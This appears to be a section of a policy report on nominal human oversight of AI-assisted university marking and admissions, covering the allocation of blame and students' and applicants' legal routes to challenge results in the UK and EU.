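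Other researchers have taken up Green's demand for evidence but still see a role for individual reviewers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) discusses his criticism and examines what would make oversight effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* argues that institutions have to design the technology, the reviewer's task and the organisation together, then evaluate whether the oversight works. Green is stricter mainly in wanting the evidence before anyone uses the tool. That is reasonable for summative marks and admissions, but an academic board, like an individual reviewer, can approve a document it has barely read.

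His most basic objection would remain even if reviewers caught every error. Good oversight can make it harder to argue that an institution shouldn't use a tool at all. An adviser could correct every misread transcript and still be working from a score that favours applicants who resemble those the university admitted in the past.

### The moral crumple zone

Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame from the leaders who choose a tool to the staff who operate it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest a failure takes the blame, despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

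One of Madeleine Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from a misleading reading. Plant managers had also ignored recurring filter problems.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots enough time to take over. By that standard the autopilot hadn't failed, so any failure had to be the pilots'. The adviser is in a similar position because her university's model correctly calculated 41 from the data it received, and under the policy she makes the decision. If the applicant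 with the unread transcript page complains, the rejection has only the adviser's name on it.

Elish doesn't claim that blame always falls this way. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. She also limits her argument to how people perceive blame, which may differ from legal liability.

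Later experiments partly support her. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, with no clear sign of who was at fault. They assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human member. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the studies.

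Other findings on blame are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants oversaw a system that left them with one to six options. The number of options made little difference to how responsible they held the AI and its developer. A university therefore can't assume that people will blame the designers of a process just because the reviewer had little choice. It also shouldn't treat a reviewer's apology as proof that she was at fault.

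### What the institution owes the reviewer

A reviewer should answer only for what she could control. It is fair to ask the adviser whether she used her three minutes honestly, but the managers who set that limit and chose to use an unexplained score should answer for those choices. A review requires information, time, competence, authority and freedom to disagree. If the managers can't give her these, they shouldn't record her as the person who made the decision.

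The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training should include cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career when managers measure throughput. The adviser's manager, then, shouldn't count her overrides as delays and also criticise her for confirming a bad rejection.

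She also needs a way to say she couldn't review a file, because her screen only lets her confirm or change the outcome. A third button, "not reviewed", could hold the decision and send the file to someone with more time. If nobody punished her for using it and she pressed it for 40 of the 120 files, the university would learn that its timetable doesn't work. When something goes wrong, the investigation should begin with what she could see on her screen and how long she had.

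The marker is in a different position because she had the essays, the expertise and the power to change the marks. How much blame she deserves for releasing 30 essays unread depends partly on how much time the university gave her. It can reasonably ask why she didn't read the 30 if she had enough time to review all 80 fully, but if it allowed only enough for a quick scan, it planned for essays to go unread.

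## How a student or applicant can challenge the result

The students behind the 30 essays that the marker released unread have good grounds for a complaint, but they don't know it, because their feedback looks like everyone else's. The applicant whose second transcript page the software missed is no better informed, since his rejection mentions neither a score nor a missing grade. Contestation means a challenge by the affected person that can lead to a fresh look and a different outcome. To have a realistic chance of it, a student or applicant needs:

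- to know that an AI tool proposed the mark, drafted the feedback or scored the application;
- a reason specific enough to dispute, such as "you do not consider any counter-argument", which she can check against her essay, unlike "competition was strong";
- a record of what the reviewer saw and did;
- a fresh reviewer with the power to change the outcome;
- a decision in time to matter, which for an applicant means before the course is full.

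### The bar on academic judgement

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain for free to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). But section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines this as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, so a decision isn't academic judgement just because an academic made it.

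The bar on complaints about academic judgment normally covers marks, degree classes and whether feedback is "correct or adequate". The OIA can still look at whether the university's procedures were fair, what the facts are, how the university considered the evidence and whether there are signs of bias. Universities can also apply the bar in their own procedures, as the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* does, so a student may face it long before she reaches the OIA.

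The words "to the extent that" allow the OIA to reject one part of a complaint and consider another. The High Court's *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education* (2013) concerned a student who had received no marks for an essay because of plagiarism, which the OIA treated as a matter of academic judgement. Sir Stephen Sedley, who gave permission for the case to proceed, thought that some allegations of plagiarism need no academic judgement, such as when the only question is whether the student used quotation marks, but he decided only that the point was arguable. The OIA's current guidance is that plagiarism "normally" involves academic judgement.

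The student who wrote the congestion-charge essay could divide her complaint in a similar way. Anyone can see that page three has a paragraph about night cleaners, but it takes an expert to decide whether it works as a counter-argument and what it is worth. The bar applies if she writes "my mark should be higher", and may apply if she writes "the feedback is wrong", so she would do better to ask whether the marker read page three.

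### Whether an expert formed a view

Jim Dickinson, an associate editor at the higher education site Wonkhe, argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that academic judgement is protected because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't challenge that view, but she can challenge whether a person or an AI decided the mark, which is a question of fact that the OIA can examine. He warns that a university that lets staff sign off AI marks could therefore lose its usual defence against appeals.

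The argument is convincing for the 30 unread essays, because the marker formed no view of them. It is much weaker for an essay that she read with the proposed mark of 62 in front of her. That mark probably influenced her, but a colleague's mark can influence a second marker too. Universities still treat the second marker's decision as academic judgement.

Dickinson also claims that a first pass by AI saves time only if the academic doesn't really redo the thinking, in which case the judgement is no longer hers. That is true when the academic just scans proposed marks, but notes-first marking also saves some time. The problem also arises without AI. In Wonkhe's *Academic judgement*, Dickinson had already imagined a judge refusing the protection to a university whose staff had 15 minutes to read, grade and comment on a 2,000-word essay.

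Even if the student wins this argument, she doesn't automatically get a higher mark. The usual remedy would be for an expert to mark the essay properly. The new mark would then be protected as an academic judgement, whether it was higher or lower than the old one.

### The MBA student's complaint

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises a case (CS072506) in which an MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic to be useful and that a detection tool had identified parts of the feedback as AI-generated. The student wanted the work reconsidered and more detailed feedback. The university replied that nobody had used AI and that its markers followed a standard template. It also saw no difference in style between the flagged passages and the rest.

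The OIA found the complaint Not Justified. It thought giving more weight to the marker's account of how they marked the dissertation than to a detection tool was reasonable, since these tools can be unreliable. It treated the quality of the feedback as academic judgement. The university had also followed its procedures, including double marking and a report from an external examiner.

The decision seems right on those facts, but it shows how little evidence a student can collect from outside the marking process. This student had only the text of the feedback and a tool's guess about it, while the marker could answer the allegation simply by describing how they had marked the work.

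Dickinson points out that the marker's account changes once AI is officially part of the process. In the invented case, everyone would agree that the tool drafted the feedback, and the dispute would be about what the marker did before she released it. She is unlikely to remember one essay out of 80, so a log, or the dated notes from notes-first marking, would be better evidence for either side.

### LSE's rule on challenges

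The London School of Economics (LSE) seems to rule out such disputes in advance. Gordon and Walker state in their guidance for LSE staff that the school will not accept challenges to academic judgement where AI-assisted feedback has been "appropriately used".

LSE has rules on who reads and marks the work, and it requires staff to tell students when and how they use AI. A student who says that her lecturer released the feedback without reading her essay is claiming that AI was not used "appropriately". That is a dispute about facts and procedure, and LSE can't remove it from the OIA's remit by calling it academic judgement, because the 2004 Act sets the OIA's limits.

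Dickinson's argument and LSE's rule are therefore compatible, because the rule protects a mark that an expert reached with some help from AI, while his argument applies when no expert reached one. The rule's wording could still discourage students from challenging a mark, since many will think they can't challenge anything involving AI. LSE could prevent this by adding that students may always ask whether a marker read their work.

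### The OIA's draft Scheme

The OIA plans to replace its rules with a shorter Scheme. The draft defines academic judgement as a decision that "can only be made by someone who has the appropriate academic expertise". Dickinson stresses the word "someone", which presumably excludes software. This supports his argument a little, but the OIA was probably trying to distinguish expert decisions from other decisions by academics, and may not have had AI in mind.

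The draft explanatory note is more useful to a student. In it, the OIA confirms that it can check whether a university followed its marking and moderation procedures. It also confirms that it settles disputed facts on the balance of probability, so the student would have to show only that the marker probably didn't read her essay. Universities must also answer the OIA's reasonable requests for information, which could include a request for the review log.

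Other changes would make her complaint harder. She would have six months to complain after the university's final decision, half the present limit. Dickinson notes in *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity* that the current rules always give students a chance to respond to the university's comments, whereas under the draft note, the OIA would only "generally" share information. This matters in a dispute about a log, because the university holds it and the student needs to see it before she can question it.

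None of these changes has taken effect. The consultation has closed, and the OIA expects its Board to consider the outcome in the winter and any new Scheme to start in autumn 2027.

### The four safeguards and the gap they leave

Data protection law offers a separate route, which has no exception for academic judgement and is open to applicants as well as students. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, applies when an organisation takes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means. The organisation must have measures that:

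- provide the person with information about the decision;
- enable them to make representations about it;
- enable them to obtain human intervention;
- enable them to contest it.

A university that believes its adviser made the decision will see no reason to offer these safeguards. If her review was only nominal, the law requires them, but the applicant never hears about them. To claim them, he has to show that she wasn't meaningfully involved, and for that he needs the kind of information the first safeguard would have given him.

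He can find one argument in the Act. For the intelligence services, Parliament chose a looser test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The adviser's "confirm" button would satisfy that test. Parliament used different words for universities and other ordinary organisations, which suggests that for them the opportunity to step in isn't enough.

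Article 22C requires "human intervention" but doesn't require the reviewer to be new to the case or to read the whole file. The Secretary of State can add detail by regulation, and the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), includes a chapter on the safeguards. In the meantime, a university might send the file back to the same adviser with the same score on her screen, which would be hard to defend as a genuine chance to contest the decision.

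### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

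A good explanation of this kind would let the applicant see at once what had gone wrong: "The system had no final-year average for you. With the average on your transcript, your score would have been 53, not 41."

The right to an explanation comes from the GDPR's rules on access to information about automated decisions, so a nominal human reviewer can also make it unclear whether this right applies. The *SCHUFA* judgment reduces the problem in the EU, because a score can itself count as the automated decision. British courts can consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow it.

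Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids the problem almost entirely because it covers decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, whether or not a person was involved. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a student or applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the institution for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not give them a right to a new decision. It also depends on the high-risk classification, and the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for education to December 2027, so applicants probably shouldn't rely on it before then.

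| Route | When it applies | What the person can get | Effect of a nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIA complaint, England and Wales | A student complains about procedure, facts or bias | A recommendation, such as a new marking | Gives the student an argument, if she can prove it |
| Article 22C, UK | A significant decision was solely automated | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Hides the safeguards without legally removing them |
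| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, EU | A decision was solely automated, which can include a score that others rely on heavily | An explanation of how the data led to the result | Makes the right harder to claim |
| Article 86, EU | A significant decision was based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision | None |

### What universities tell students about AI

A student can't use any of these routes unless she suspects that AI was involved. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on use of artificial intelligence in marking and feedback*, published in May 2026, suggests a declaration for markers to share with students well before marking starts. The declaration tells students that a human marker wrote their feedback with support from AI, and has boxes for checking spelling and grammar, adjusting the tone, confirming that comments match the criteria, and "other".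 It ends by assuring students that a human has reviewed and approved all the feedback.

This is a good start, especially for the limited uses Exeter allows. But a declaration written before marking can't show what happened to a particular essay. It also has no box for "proposed your mark", which a student in the invented case most needs to know.

Exeter's guidance also requires a human subject expert to read students' assessed work and to review any AI output before release, and this rule would help her more. If a marker breaks a rule like this, the student can complain about procedure, which the OIA may examine, without having to show that her essay deserved a higher mark.

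England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, also favours openness. *Making AI work for students* (2026), its joint report with the sector body Advance HE, draws on conversations with over 300 students and staff from more than 120 institutions. It suggests that good practice is likely to include telling students clearly where and how AI helped to produce teaching materials and feedback. This is advice, and a binding rule seems unlikely soon. In a blog post with the same title, directors from the two organisations (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) say they are mindful that heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation.

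### What students want from a human marker

Gordon and Walker cite a survey of more than 6,000 students who valued AI feedback because it was immediate and easy to understand, but rated human feedback as more trustworthy. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Washington State pilot of Colleague AI, which involved 21 teachers and more than 600 school students. The students liked quick, personalised comments but wanted their teachers to see their work. Teachers and students valued comments far more than numerical scores, which they found inconsistent or opaque. Four of the study's nine researchers work for Colleague AI.

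Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, points to studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students often distrusted AI grading. Dickinson is wary of such surveys because students asked about "AI marking" don't know what kind of marking is meant or whether a person will be involved. His caution is reasonable, since a student might accept AI that tidies up her lecturer's notes but object strongly to AI that proposes her mark.

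Gordon and Walker mention research in which students rated AI feedback higher when they wrongly believed that a person had written it. Disclosing the AI's role may therefore lower students' ratings of the same comments, which gives a department some reason not to disclose it. But a student who discovers the AI's role later will probably trust the university even less than if it had been open from the start.

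### When the comments don't match the mark

A student may first suspect a problem when warm comments accompany a low mark. In the LSE scenario where this happens, some of the students appeal. AI tools could make such appeals more common, since the models Zhao and colleagues tested gave upbeat feedback on almost everything.

A mismatch between the mark and the comments gives a student something specific to ask about, but doesn't show which is wrong. The mark may be too low or the praise too generous. The marker may even have done her job by correcting the mark, then forgotten to change the comments. The student should ask her to explain the difference. If she can't, the mark should be reviewed again.

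Many students will never send that email. Dickinson cites research by Public First in which 36% of students said their biggest barrier to complaining was doubt that it would make a difference, and a quarter feared consequences for their grades or relationships with staff. Only 8% had heard of the OIA. A simple way to ask a question without making a formal complaint would probably help more students than another right of appeal.

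### Why applicants are worse placed

Under its current guidance, the OIA can't look at complaints from people whose application a university has rejected or handled badly, because they were never registered students. The few exceptions are for people who are or were at the university, and none would help an applicant who studied abroad.

A rejected applicant would still be outside the draft Scheme, although it seems more generous. Under it, the OIA will "not normally" consider admissions complaints, and people count as students once they accept an offer, but a rejected applicant has no offer to accept.

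The applicant therefore depends on the university's own procedure. SPA, a programme that promoted fair admissions in the UK, has published a good-practice statement with a checklist and a template form for applicants' complaints and appeals. At the University of Cambridge, an applicant sends an appeal to the college concerned and explains why it is eligible. Someone in the college decides whether it is, and the process also provides for external reviewers. These reviewers are an advantage, but an applicant who has received only a generic rejection will struggle to explain why anyone should reconsider it.

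An applicant has less time than a student to challenge a result, because a university can't easily give him a place that has already gone to someone else. It can correct a student's mark months later, though she may lose a job or a place on another course because of the delay.

### The student's challenge from first email to remedy

Suppose the congestion-charge essay was among the 30 that the marker released unread. The student receives her mark of 62 and writes to the marker the same day: "The feedback says I don't consider any counter-argument, but page three discusses night cleaners and proposes an exemption. Did you read that passage before you released the mark? Did an AI tool suggest the mark or draft this comment?"

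In the best case, the marker opens the essay, sees the mistake and asks a colleague to mark it without seeing the original mark of 62 or the feedback. The colleague gives it 67 and writes a new comment, which takes him 25 minutes in all. The student has her answer within a week.

The marker might instead reply that marks are a matter of academic judgement. The student then appeals on procedural grounds, citing the university's rule that an expert must read all assessed work. She asks for the AI's proposed mark, its draft feedback and the review log. She can also make a subject access request, which the university must normally answer within a month. Under the *Nowak* ruling, an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, and the university would struggle to argue that an AI's comments on her essay are not.

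The log shows that the marker had the essay open for 20 seconds and changed nothing. She could have read it on paper, so the appeal panel asks her, and she admits that she didn't read the last 30 essays. The panel then orders the new marking. It should do the same for the other 29 students, whose feedback had no false comment to alert them. At 25 minutes each, the 30 essays take twelve and a half hours. The university also has to decide whether marks can go down. If they can, it should warn students before they appeal, although the warning will discourage some of them from appealing.

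If the panel refuses, she can go to the OIA, which can recommend a new marking but can't award the 67 itself. This takes much longer. According to Dickinson, complaints reached the OIA an average of 99 days after universities had finished with them in 2025, and *Complaining to the OIA* gives the OIA's average handling time as 81 days. Together, these add about six months to the time the university took.

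If the marker had used notes-first marking and her notes had mentioned the night cleaners, she could show that she had read page three. The dispute would then be only about one false comment that she failed to delete.

### The applicant's challenge from first email to remedy

On 2 March, the applicant with the missing transcript page receives a rejection citing strong competition. The course will be full by 30 April.

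He replies the same day: "Did software score or rank my application? If so, which grades did it use? My final-year average is on page two of my transcript. Please check that someone has considered it, and keep a place open while you do." A helpful admissions office could settle this within days by entering the missing average and having an adviser who hadn't seen either score read the file and decide.

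Suppose the office waits until 16 March, then answers that a member of staff reviewed his application and that the office doesn't give individual feedback. He now asks for the Article 22C safeguards, arguing that the staff member's review wasn't meaningful. In case the university disagrees, he also asks for a copy of his personal data and asks the university to complete any data that is incomplete, because neither right depends on who took the decision.

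The university has a month to respond. On 16 April the applicant receives a record with the entry "score 41, final-year average missing", and he sends page two again. Completing the record doesn't by itself oblige the university to reconsider him, but his score would now be 53, above the cut-off of 50, so the original recommendation to reject him would no longer have a basis. A second adviser reads his whole file and offers him a place on 27 April, three days before the course fills.

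The university's reply could easily have come too late, because the law allows two more months for a complex request, which would have extended the deadline to 16 June. By then the most useful remedy would have been a guaranteed place the following year. He could have complained to the ICO or gone to court, but neither would have been likely to help him before the course began.

This version also depends on him guessing what went wrong. An applicant who hears only that competition was strong has no reason to mention page two of his transcript, and most would simply apply elsewhere.

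### What would make these challenges realistic

The table lists changes that would help students and applicants. The costs are based on the invented caseloads of 80 essays and 120 applications, and on assumed numbers of challenges.

| Change | What it gives the person | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell students, for each assignment, whether AI proposed marks or drafted feedback | Knowledge that AI was involved | A few minutes per assignment, and perhaps less trust in the feedback |
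| Require a saved mark and notes before the AI output opens | A record that the marker formed a view | One to two minutes per essay, or up to 2 hours 40 minutes for 80 |
| Give disputed essays to a colleague who hasn't seen the mark | A fresh reviewer | 25 minutes per essay, or 1 hour 40 minutes for four challenges |
| Show applicants the grades the software extracted, before it scores them | A chance to correct mistakes before any decision | Software changes, plus 24 minutes of staff time if 12 applicants send corrections that take two minutes each |
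| State missing data and the main reasons in rejections | Something specific to dispute | Software changes and more queries |
| Let any rejected applicant ask for a full reading without the score | A fresh reviewer, with no argument about Article 22C | 12 minutes per file, or 2 hours for ten requests |
| Hold two places until appeals are finished | A remedy that still matters | A delay for two other applicants, and a risk of empty places |

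For the student, the saved notes matter most because they are evidence recorded before anyone knows there will be a dispute. They also protect a marker who did read the essay.

For the applicant, checking the extracted grades brings the most benefit for the effort. He would notice the missing average before the model scored him and wouldn't need to appeal. This check wouldn't help someone whose data is correct but whose previous university the model undervalues. That applicant needs a second reader and a place that is still free. Of these changes, admissions offices are most likely to resist holding places. They could limit the burden with short deadlines, such as ten days to appeal and ten more for a decision.
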